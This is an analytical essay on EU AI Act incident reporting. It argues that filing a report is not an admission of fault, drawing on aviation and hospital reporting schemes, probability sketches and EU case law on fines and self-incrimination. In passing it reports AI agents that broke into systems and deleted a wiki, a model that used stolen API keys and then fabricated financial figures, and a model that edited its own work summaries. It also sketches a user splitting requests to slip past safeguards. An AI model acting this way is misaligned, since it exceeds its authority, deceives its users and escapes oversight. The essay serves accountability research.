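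The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller's record. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it waives the penalty if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must be able to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it.

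NASA says it has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and has sent over 8,150 alerts to bodies able to correct a hazard. These totals are large for a voluntary scheme, but nobody knows how many reports pilots would have filed without the waiver.

Denmark comes closer to an experiment, because its rules changed twice. In 1997 its freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a 2007 presentation by Christensen, one of its directors. In August 2001 a new law made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. Airline and private pilots, air traffic controllers, certified mechanics and airports all had to report. A controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined on the basis of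 the report, except after an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Failing to report is punishable by a fine, and breaching the reporter's confidentiality is an offence (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024).

The best-known result comes from Danish air traffic control. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation safety network, gives 980 reports in the first year, against 15 the year before, but the 980 included many minor events of kinds that controllers had not reported before. Losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison. Reports of these rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is still a large increase, roughly threefold. Reports of operational problems in flight, a category that had existed under the old rules, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's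 *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

It is impossible to say how much of this increase came from protection, because the law also introduced a duty to report and a penalty for not reporting, and the air traffic control company set up a new investigation department and briefed its controllers at length. The fall in 1998, when reports dropped by about half after the authority lost the ability to keep them secret, is better evidence about confidentiality, though it covers only one country and a single change.

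The exclusion of accidents may matter most for AI. ASRS and the Danish law protect people who report close calls and mistakes, but the protection does not cover accidents. The EU's reporting duty for AI providers starts at about that point. The aviation figures are therefore good evidence that protection encourages people to report near misses, but only indirect evidence about serious incidents.

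### Just culture

Aviation specialists call the principle behind these exceptions just culture. Under it, people who report honest mistakes are not punished for them. EU Regulation 376/2014, which governs incident reporting in civil aviation, puts this into law. It defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for acts, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

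The psychologist James Reason, who helped to develop the idea, contrasts it in the guide's foreword with the "no-blame" culture that some organisations tried in the 1990s. He thought a no-blame policy failed to deal with people who wilfully and repeatedly took risks, and offered no way to tell a culpable act from an innocent one. He writes that aviation organisations that have tried to make that distinction have judged only about 10% of the acts that contributed to bad events to be culpable. If so, an organisation can promise not to punish the large majority of unsafe acts while still punishing the culpable ones.

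New Zealand's experience is closer to the AI Office's position, because the regulator itself receives the reports there. Its civil aviation authority keeps safety investigations apart from law enforcement and passes information between the two only when someone has been reckless. But the country's aviation law still made mere carelessness an offence. According to GAIN, the authority did not believe it could fully convince pilots and airlines of its good intentions while that wording remained, and thought this was why many hesitated to report. The tenth recital's friendly statement about reports is less reassuring for the same reason, since the law behind it allows the regulator to act otherwise.

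### What hospitals add

A system that collects only reports of serious harm can miss most incidents. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim (Mansouri and colleagues, 2016), fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Both figures depend on what staff choose to report or count, so the true ratio could be quite different.

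Suppose that only one in a hundred of the eight companies' failures ends in serious harm, and that they report only those. The number of reports the central body can expect each year (λ) drops from 4 to 0.04, and its chance of receiving at least two in the same year falls from 91% to less than 0.1%. One report may be enough to act on when an event is severe and sudden. But an authority that wants to find patterns also needs reports of near misses, which the EU's reporting duty mostly leaves out.

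Wei and Heim note a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, because nobody was harmed. They also cite an emergency room study in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. For a chatbot, the comparable sources would be users and the companies that build products on the model.

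### More reports do not always mean fewer accidents

All of this evidence concerns the number of reports, not whether reporting prevents accidents. A recent disaster shows that an accident can happen even after many reports have been filed.

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American body that investigates such accidents, then reviewed the airport's data from October 2021 to December 2024. In that period the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 events in which a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of these events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The figures came from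 a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time", NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said, according to FlightGlobal.

The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had not analyzed the data enough or corrected the problem in time. Investigators told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed the close encounters one by one, asking whether someone had broken a rule, and had missed the pattern. They also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because these "made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The system had succeeded in pooling thousands of reports, but the FAA treated them as a compliance matter, which illustrates the conflict between learning and accountability.

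Safety can evidently also improve through other means while incident reporting does not. Some years after two fatal collisions in Europe in 2001 and 2002, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol said that safety had improved in every respect except the rate of incident reporting. It blamed this exception on the lack of just-culture protection in most countries. FlightGlobal reported this from an independent study.

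Some evidence suggests that reports help. The Danish authority used its new reports to trace most cases of private aircraft entering runways without permission to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. It ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Such cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. A general collapse in reporting does not explain the decline, because Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year for the whole system, close to the 2002 total. However, the numbers of cases are small, and there is no comparison with a country that ran no campaign.

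The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a system built for accountability. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari (2023) found that when US states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state's attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole for stolen encryption keys. Companies may have taken more care to prevent breaches because they had to report them. There is no comparable evidence for ASRS, and NASA describes the number of accidents its system has prevented as unknowable.

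### Pilots and nurses compared with AI companies

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary model would work for AI. A pilot can report a mistake without revealing anything to a competitor, but an AI company might have to describe its models and training data, which developers have been reluctant to share. Harm from general-purpose models also occurs in many industries at once. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders in aviation, while the Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under their rules. Even if a detailed report about a model left out the company's name, competitors could often guess it.

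The experience of American railways supports these doubts. Their regulator copied ASRS and had NASA run the new scheme, but employees could only take part if their company joined, and the protection for individual workers was not enough to bring in most companies. By 2022 only 23 of about 800 had joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

These objections are strong against a voluntary scheme for AI companies, but the EU's duty is mandatory, so a better comparison is with mandatory reporting by other large companies that compete with each other. Medical device manufacturers also have competitors and lawyers, but the law requires them to report, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they send 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration. Full coverage is also easier with a small number of companies, since the AI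 Office can keep in regular contact with 15 providers, while no aviation authority can do that with thousands of pilots.

A legal duty to report can't guarantee candor. A company can meet its deadline with a report that omits the most useful details, and an outsider may have no way to tell. Protection still matters when reporting is mandatory, because it affects how much a company writes down and passes on.

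Individuals matter too, because a company can report only what its staff tell it. The engineer who notices that a safeguard was switched off is in much the same position as the pilot who descended too early, so the evidence from aviation applies quite directly. A company could adopt just culture internally without waiting for the Commission. But Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that people hold back even in internal systems if the law requires their organisation to pass on reports with names attached. They also point out that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes are run in partnership with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. An AI company's employees would have to rely mainly on their employer's promise.

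## Why a report does not show wrongdoing

Companies and their staff hold back reports partly because they expect others to read a report as a confession. That reading confuses four things that may be true of a provider after an incident:

- its model was involved, which means that the model took part in the events leading to the harm;
- its model was a cause, which means that the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it;
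- the provider failed to take due care;
- the provider broke a legal duty.

Only a lack of care or a breach of duty is wrongdoing.

### A harmful incident at a careful company

A hypothetical company sells access to a model that can write software. Before release, its staff and outside specialists spent weeks trying to get the model to help with computer attacks. The company then trained the model to refuse such requests, added a separate program that screens conversations for signs of an attack, and closed accounts that repeatedly triggered it. No competitor takes more precautions. A user still gets around these safeguards by splitting the writing of a destructive program into several hundred small requests, sending them from twelve accounts over a month, and using a trick of wording that no researcher has described. The program wrecks the cooling equipment at a cold-storage warehouse, and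 the owner has to replace the equipment.

The model was involved because it wrote the code, and it was a cause because the user could not have written the program himself. Serious harm to property is on the Act's list, so the company has to report. But it is hard to name anything the company did wrong. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will "often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. This standard applies to precautions, so a company can meet it and still have an incident. Recital 115 of the AI Act also allows for this possibility.

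The example shows that harm without wrongdoing is possible, but not how common it is. It simply assumes that the safeguards were state of the art, which in a real inquiry is the point that the company and the AI Office would argue about. Small changes to the story give different combinations:

| Change to the story | Model involved | Model a cause | Lack of care | Breach of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
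| None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The user already had a working program and only asked the model to tidy the comments in it | Yes | No | No | No |
| The company had switched off the screening program to save money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The company took every precaution but misread the rules and reported months late | Yes | Yes | Only in reporting | Probably, of the duty to report |
| The company never assessed the risk of attacks, and no user attempted one | No | No | Yes | Yes |

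In the last of these cases the company has behaved worse than in the original story, yet it has no incident to report.

### The argument in three premises

The rules on reporting supply the argument that the tenth recital lacks:

1. Harm, and the model's involvement in it, trigger the duty to report. A breach by the provider does not.
2. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so a provider often has to report before it knows the causes.
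3. The report states facts to the best of the provider's knowledge.
4. Therefore, a provider that files a report asserts nothing about its own fault.

A provider that files a report conveys at most that it believes the conditions for reporting are met, and its own fault is not one of those conditions. The law also requires a driver to stop after a collision and give his name. Doing so conveys that he was in a collision, but not that he caused it, because blameless drivers have to stop too.

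The argument depends mainly on Premise 1. Premise 2 adds that a provider filing an early report does not even concede that the model caused the harm. Premise 3 addresses the worry that the form itself might force the provider to confess. Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine items of information, and none of them is a judgement on whether the provider took due care or obeyed the law.

### How well the premises hold

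The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of the draft guidance on high-risk systems, quotes the definition of a serious incident, which begins "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". "Malfunctioning" describes the product rather than the developer's conduct, and even careful manufacturers' products can fail. Because of the word "or", the definition also covers incidents in which nothing malfunctioned, such as the misuse of a model that worked as its developer intended.

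Premise 1 has an exception, however. One of the four listed harms, the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, is itself a breach of law, so a provider that reports it states that somebody has broken the law. Often this will be someone else. If an employer uses a product built on the model to reject applicants because of their ethnicity, the employer has infringed its obligations, and the provider reports only its model's part. But if a chatbot that the provider runs itself exposes users' health records, the infringement may be the provider's.

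The suspicion standard helps little here because it covers only the causal link. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory may only suspect that its model led to the infringement, but the measure is worded as if the infringement did happen. A provider could still write that an infringement may have occurred, and should do so if the law is unclear. But filing a report in this category can come close to an admission, so the unqualified sentence in the tenth recital is too broad.

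Premise 2 is true of the initial report but less true of later ones. An initial report resembles the alerts AI companies already generate internally. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for software developers, explains that when the monitoring system flags an agent, someone needs to review what the agent did. The flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed its instructions. By the final report, the company will usually know whether its model was a cause and will have to report it. The argument then depends on premise 1, which is enough because a company can cause harm without having been careless.

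Premise 2 also depends on the Code, since Article 55 does not mention suspicion. So a provider outside the Code that files a report will find it harder to argue that it conceded nothing about its model's role.

Another limit is that the standard covers doubt about causes but not about severity. If a company reports an event that may be too mild to qualify, it cannot cite a clear duty to report, and observers may look for another reason, such as a bad conscience. The tenth recital, read literally, does not help such a company either, because it mentions only the reporting of "a serious incident". It would be odd to think worse of a company for reporting more than it must, but that objection rests on fairness, not on the argument from duty.

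Premise 3 is accurate but incomplete. As the law firm act legal puts it, the duty is to report what is known, not to know the unknowable immediately. But a plain statement of fact can be damaging even if it includes no judgement.

### The act of reporting and the contents of the report

Measure 9.2 requires the root cause analysis to cover "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", meaning the precautions that a provider takes against large-scale harm. In the warehouse case, the user circumvented safeguards that worked as designed. A failure means that a safeguard did not work, for reasons that may be innocent or damning. The company's final report might explain that the user had spread his requests over twelve accounts in a way that the screening program could not connect, or that the program had been off for eleven days because nobody restarted it after an update. Either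 explanation would answer the same item in Measure 9.2, but only the second shows a lack of care.

Data on near misses could be even more damaging. A signatory has to include any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, and the Code gives near misses as an example. If the report shows that the screening program had caught forty similar attempts in the previous two months, the company evidently had a warning, and the AI Office will want to know how it responded. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework when serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. If a company had forty warnings and made no reassessment, its own report might therefore be evidence that it had been careless and had departed from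 the Code. It couldn't leave the data out to protect itself, because Measure 9.2 allows redactions only where other EU law requires them.

Corrective measures are easier to misread. Every report describes what the company has done in response, and a simple fix can suggest that the company should have made it earlier. Sometimes it should have, but the right precaution is much easier to see once people know which attack succeeded. If the company in the warehouse case starts comparing requests across accounts, that shows such a check was possible. Whether the company was careless for lacking one depends on what it knew before the attack.

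Filing a report is therefore not an admission of wrongdoing, though the report may contain one. The driver who stops and gives his name admits nothing, but if he adds that he was reading a message when he hit the other car, he has admitted something that matters. act legal applies the same distinction when it compares AI incident reports with data breach notifications under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The firm notes that reporting a breach "does not automatically lead to sanctions". An authority can still fine a company for what its report describes, without treating the act of reporting as evidence against it. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

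### The practical argument

A different argument for the tenth recital is that providers would send fewer reports if authorities treated them as confessions. When it is unclear whether an event is serious enough to report, the provider makes the first decision. If a report will count against the provider, it has a reason to decide that the event is not serious enough, or to write as little as possible.

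Hennis also thinks a provider with an ambiguous event will tend to argue that it falls below the reporting threshold "because filing looks like conceding", and that the drafters wrote the recital to solve this problem. He assumed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident, which is doubtful, but his point about incentives does not depend on it. He is too optimistic, though, when he writes that the recital removes the concession, because a company's lawyers will still worry that readers will treat a report as a concession despite the recital.

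The practical argument is about the consequences of a policy. It could be right even if nearly every company that reported had been careless, because an authority might still gain more from the information than it lost by not using the reports against those companies. The argument from premises is about what a report means, so it would hold even if companies reported everything regardless of the consequences. The two arguments also need different evidence. Danish aviation reports fell in number after the authority lost the ability to keep them secret, which supports the practical argument but has no bearing on whether a report asserts fault. That depends on the wording of the Act and the Code.

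People who confuse the logical argument with the practical one make mistakes in both directions. The AI Office may find evidence of fault in a report's contents or elsewhere, so a company would be wrong to claim that it should not be fined because its report was not an admission. A critic might call the recital pointless because companies with a legal duty to report must do so anyway. This objection applies only to the practical argument, and although fair, it overlooks how much discretion a vague threshold leaves companies.

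### Why the number of reports is a poor measure of care

A report is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. A company can report only the incidents it detects, and careful companies tend to detect more of them, so a company with more reports is not necessarily more careless.

Suppose a careful provider has 2 serious incidents a year and detects 90% of them, while a careless one has 5 and detects 30%. If each reports every incident it detects, the careful provider files an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 reports a year and the careless one files 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The careful provider files more reports even though it has fewer than half as many incidents. On average, 3.5 of the careless provider's incidents go unreported each year, compared with 0.2 of the careful provider's.

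This result depends on the numbers, and fairly small changes reverse it:

| Change | Careful provider's reports | Careless provider's reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| The careless provider detects 40% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| The careful provider detects 70% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| The careless provider has 7 incidents | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Both detect 90% | 1.8 | 4.5 |

If only one of these numbers changes, the careless provider files more reports than the careful one when it detects more than 36% of its incidents, when it has more than 6 incidents, or when the careful provider detects less than 75% of its own. Because the careless provider has 2.5 times as many incidents, the careful one files more reports only if its detection rate is more than 2.5 times as high. If the careless provider had ten times as many incidents, even a careful provider that detected every incident would file more reports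 only if the careless one detected less than 10%. Report counts are therefore most misleading when companies differ a lot in how well they monitor their models but only moderately in how safe the models are.

Report counts also vary by chance. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the careful provider files more reports than the careless one in about 45% of years, fewer in about 32%, and the same number in the remaining 23%. An authority that ranked the two on a single year's count would learn almost nothing about which is more careful.

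A report can raise the probability of fault without establishing it. Suppose that an authority receives a report and knows only that one of these two providers sent it. With the original detection rates, the chance that it came from the careless provider is 1.5 out of 3.3, or about 45%, so the report is very slight evidence in the sender's favour. If both providers detect 90% of their incidents, the chance is 4.5 out of 6.3, or about 71%, and the authority has reason to be suspicious. Even then, about 2 of the careless provider's 5 incidents would presumably have happened to a careful company as well. Allowing for these, the chance that proper care would have prevented the reported incident is about 43%, which would justify further questions but not a fine.

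Nobody has published real detection rates for AI providers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported, so a rate of 90% is possible in a mature field. But that figure relies on at least ten reporting systems besides the main one, and a bird strike often leaves visible damage. OpenAI's documentation warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

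One report may also cover many events. In September 2026, OpenAI published six accounts of models behaving in unintended ways. One described an unreleased model that had altered the summaries it used to continue its own work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company found 27 instances of such editing and warned that the six reports did not reflect how often misalignment occurs. Measure 9.3 similarly allows signatories to combine similar serious incidents in one report if they fall within the same reporting period.

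### What a missing report means

A lack of reports does not show that a company is innocent either. In the example above, the careful provider goes a year without a report about 17% of the time and the careless one about 22% of the time. If the authority initially thought a company equally likely to be either, a year without a report should raise the probability it assigns to the company being careless from 50% to 57%. If the careless provider were better at detecting incidents, a year without a report would again be evidence that a company is careful. An authority therefore needs to know how well a company looks for incidents before it can interpret a lack of reports.

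Silence can also mean that the company knew about an event but thought it fell below the threshold, or preferred not to tell anyone. The wiki incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which is true. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day after they published. Its leadership had reportedly known for weeks, but the company may have had no duty to report it.

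There were other cases like the wiki. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only after third parties had made them public, including the intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

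In California, a company may have no duty to report even a well-documented attack by its own agents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the state's reporting threshold as a high bar, which advocates of stricter rules want lowered to cover incidents like the summer's hackings. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Until the law changes, the fact that a company has reported no incidents to the state is weak evidence that its models have stayed under control. In Europe, reports go to the authorities and not to the public, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has filed any.

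### Failures presented as candour

A more cynical objection is that the tenth recital helps companies present their failures as candour. A company whose agent has broken into someone else's computers can announce that it reported the incident, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that others should be equally open. The announcement then draws public attention away from the break-in and towards the company's honesty.

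OpenAI's voluntary disclosures show why someone might worry about this. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published with the six accounts on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, but the company's own investigators assess whether to publish it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but has set no timetable for complex ones. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been a complex case, so there is no timetable for the kind of incident that outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI also said that the six accounts did not include every case it knew of.

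The disclosures still had substance. In one, a model asked for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use) and used them without authorisation. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. A company interested only in its image would probably not have chosen that example. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

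The main reply to the objection is that filing a report because the law requires it is not a confession, but it earns the company no special credit either. The recital gives a company no ground for asking to be judged more leniently on the facts. A disclosure also does not end the matter. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the AI Office sent both companies information requests about the summer's break-ins after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient.

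In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would be wrongdoing in the sense used here. The disclosures have given the Commission a reason to investigate, but it would have to establish such a failure from what the companies knew and did before the tests.

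This reply works better for reports under Article 55 than for voluntary publications, because a company that publishes voluntarily picks the cases and can leave out the worst. Article 55 determines what a company must report, even if a vague threshold leaves it some room. The best check on selective reporting is evidence the company doesn't control, like the edit history of the German wiki.

Other developers will also notice that the two companies facing possible proceedings both disclosed their incidents. OpenAI had little choice, because the attack on Hugging Face was already public. But before a company reports an incident that nobody else has noticed, its lawyers will want to know what protection it has beyond a recital.

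## What legal protection a reporting company has

The tenth recital itself gives a company little legal protection. It is an introductory paragraph of a voluntary code, so its main legal use is in interpreting the commitments that follow. A company could cite it if the AI Office argued that filing a report proved carelessness. The company could not claim immunity under it, because the Code cannot change the AI Act, and the Act's rule on fines has no exemption for companies that report. Even full adherence to the Code isn't a complete defence. In the Code's statement of objectives, Samwald and colleagues wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

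The EU law doctrine of the protection of legitimate expectations sometimes binds an authority to assurances it has given, provided they were precise, unconditional and consistent. The recital is a weak basis for such a claim because it is a statement by the signatories, not a promise by the Commission.

### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the Act's rule on fines for these providers, sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and at €15 million for smaller ones. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

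The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules only if it finds that the provider did so "intentionally or negligently". This requirement protects a reporting company more than the recital does. The company in the warehouse example took every precaution and still had an incident. The Commission could not lawfully fine it, because the incident alone proves neither an infringement nor negligence.

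A careless company has no such defence. If it left its screening program off, the Commission can fine it for failing to mitigate the risk, even if it reported the attack on time. If it also did not report the attack, it has infringed Article 55(1)(c). Article 101's rule on misleading answers to formal requests does not explicitly cover false statements in an incident report. But a misleading report would hardly meet the duty to report the relevant information, so the Commission could probably treat it as an infringement of Article 55.

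The time limits on fines also favour reporting. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the fining procedure, the European Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Every request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If the conduct continues, the five years begin only when it stops. A failure to report arguably continues until the company reports, in which case the five years would not begin until then.

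Whether fines give a company a reason to report depends on how likely the authority is to find out anyway. Let p be the probability that the AI Office learns of an incident the company has not reported, and q the probability that a report leads to a fine for the underlying breach. Let F be that fine, and R the additional fine for not reporting. If discovery always leads to both fines, silence costs the company p × (F + R) on average and reporting costs q × F. Reporting is cheaper when

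q < p × (1 + R/F).

Suppose R is half of F. If the chance of discovery is 30%, reporting is cheaper as long as the chance that it leads to a fine (q) is below 45%. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the limit falls to 15%. A careful company, whose q is close to zero, should report almost regardless of the chance of discovery, while a company certain to be at fault (q = 1) should report only if that chance is above two thirds. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation and possible lower fines for cooperation, but it shows that the present rules are weakest for the companies with the worst breaches, which have the least reason to report them.

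Outsiders and employees can make it more likely that an infringement is discovered. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes two channels that the AI Office has opened. Companies that build on a provider's model can complain about infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which include the incident reporting rules, but they have to identify themselves. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

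### Confidentiality and demands for information

Under the Code's fourth recital, the AI Office will treat information from signatories in accordance with Article 78 of the Act. *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, lists what authorities must protect, including trade secrets and source code, as well as investigations and the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it.

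Article 78 limits disclosure of a report to outsiders such as competitors and journalists, but it does not stop the European Commission from relying on the report when it decides on a fine. *Recital 167* gives the rule's purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities and does not mention making companies more willing to report.

Confidentiality also has exceptions. Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law. Where necessary, the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential, so an American agency might see a report filed in Brussels.

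A company does not gain much by reporting very little, because Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Article 55, or any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for the answers.

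If the Commission later opens proceedings, the regulation on procedure allows the accused company to use documents from the Commission's file only in those proceedings or related ones under the Act. The regulation puts no such limit on the Commission, which may disclose and use information necessary to prove an infringement. Companies that voluntarily supply documents agree that the Commission may give the accused company access to them, subject to rules that protect business secrets. A competitor's outside lawyers could therefore see a developer's voluntary briefing.

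### What a company can refuse to answer

The main limit on the Commission's power to demand information comes from competition law. In 1989 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a questionnaire the Commission had sent to Orkem, a chemicals company it suspected of fixing prices. According to a case note, *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, Orkem had to give facts about meetings with other producers and hand over its documents about them. It did not have to set out the steps producers had taken or considered to support higher prices, because answering would have amounted to a confession.

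In a parallel judgment of the same day, the Court of Justice (1989) explained that the Commission can compel a company to provide facts and documents, even if they help to prove that the company committed an infringement. It cannot compel the company to give answers that might involve "an admission on its part of the existence of an infringement" that the Commission has to prove. Companies have no general right to silence in such cases.

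A later case shows which questions a company must answer. In 1997 the European Commission asked a German steel tube maker about meetings at which it suspected producers had agreed on prices. It threatened a penalty of 1,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for each day without an answer. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance upheld the demands for dates, places, the names of those attending, and existing records such as minutes and travel documents. But it annulled a request to describe the purpose and decisions of any meeting for which the company had no documents. It also annulled a question about how certain agreements and the producers' meetings had influenced each other, because answering it required the company to give its own assessment.

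The same rule should apply to requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, because the judges based it on the rights of the defence, a fundamental principle that also covers preliminary inquiries. The Commission's regulation on procedure contains no clause on self-incrimination, so a company would have to rely on the case law. Individuals have more protection than companies. In DB v Consob (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court of Justice recognised a right to silence for individuals who face punitive penalties, but kept the narrower rule for companies.

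### Whether the rule covers a root cause analysis

A root cause analysis is harder to classify than an answer to a questionnaire, because it explains why the incident happened and may include a judgement on the company's own conduct. Most of the other details in a report, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), are facts.

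In one version of the warehouse case, the screening program was off for eleven days because nobody restarted it after an update. If the AI Office asks when the program stopped and who received the alerts, the company has to answer, even if the answers look bad. It also has to hand over its engineers' messages from those days. It could probably refuse to say whether leaving the program off was compatible with its duty to mitigate systemic risk. Questions about causes fall in between, because a good root cause analysis contains both facts, such as "nobody restarted the program", and assessments, such as "our restart procedure was inadequate".

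A cautious company might therefore report the facts but leave out its engineers' assessments of what went wrong. This would be safer for the company but less useful to the AI Office, which needs those assessments to warn others.

It is also unclear whether a signatory is compelled to write the analysis. The Orkem rule limits compulsion, but Article 55 requires only "relevant information", and the root cause analysis is required by a code that companies join voluntarily. The Commission could argue that a signatory agreed to provide the analysis and cannot later object that it was compelled. The company could reply that its choice was not entirely free, because reporting itself is compulsory and a provider outside the Code has to show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. This reply seems stronger if the AI Office formally demands an analysis under threat of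 a fine than if the company included one in its report without such a demand.

Once the analysis exists, it is much harder for the company to refuse to hand it over. The Commission can demand existing documents even if they are incriminating, including internal reviews that engineers wrote for their own purposes. Sending a review to the company's own lawyers wouldn't necessarily protect it. In Akzo Nobel (2010), the Court of Justice held that legal privilege in the Commission's competition investigations does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. The rule on existing documents favours a company that wrote nothing down, which gives companies some reason not to keep records.

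Orkem's protection may matter less for AI companies than for cartels. In a cartel case, the purpose of a meeting between competitors can be most of what the Commission needs to prove, so the right not to state it is valuable. In an AI incident, the technical facts may be enough. For example, if the records show that a safeguard was off for eleven days and that the company had caught forty similar attempts before the attack, the AI Office does not need the company to admit wrongdoing.

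The rule could help most with infringements of fundamental rights, where a report can come close to an admission. The provider could argue that it only has to describe what happened and that the Commission must draw the legal conclusion.

In the case about steel tubes, national authorities also could not base a competition decision on information the Commission had obtained by request. They could use it to decide whether to begin their own inquiry, but then had to ask the company for the information themselves. Even if courts extended this restriction to AI, it would help a reporting company less, because Article 55 reports go directly to national authorities where appropriate.

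### How other laws protect reports

Lawmakers elsewhere have given reporting companies more protection than the Code does. A clause can protect the act of reporting, so that nobody may hold the filing itself against the company. It can protect the report's contents, so that an authority or a court may not use them. Or it can protect the underlying facts, which would prevent a penalty or a lawsuit even if other evidence proved what happened.

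| Provision | Act of reporting | Contents of the report | Underlying facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code, tenth recital | Yes, but only as a guide to interpretation | No | No |
| US medical devices, 21 CFR 803.16 | Yes: a company may deny that its report is an admission | No | No |
| EU cybersecurity, NIS2 Directive, Article 23(1) | Yes: notifying does not in itself increase liability | No | No |
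| German data protection, BDSG section 43(4) | Only through the protection of the contents | Yes: no use in fining proceedings against the company without its consent | No |
| US cyber incidents, CIRCIA | Yes: nobody can sue a company merely for filing | Yes: the report is not admissible as evidence, and regulators can use it only in limited cases | No |
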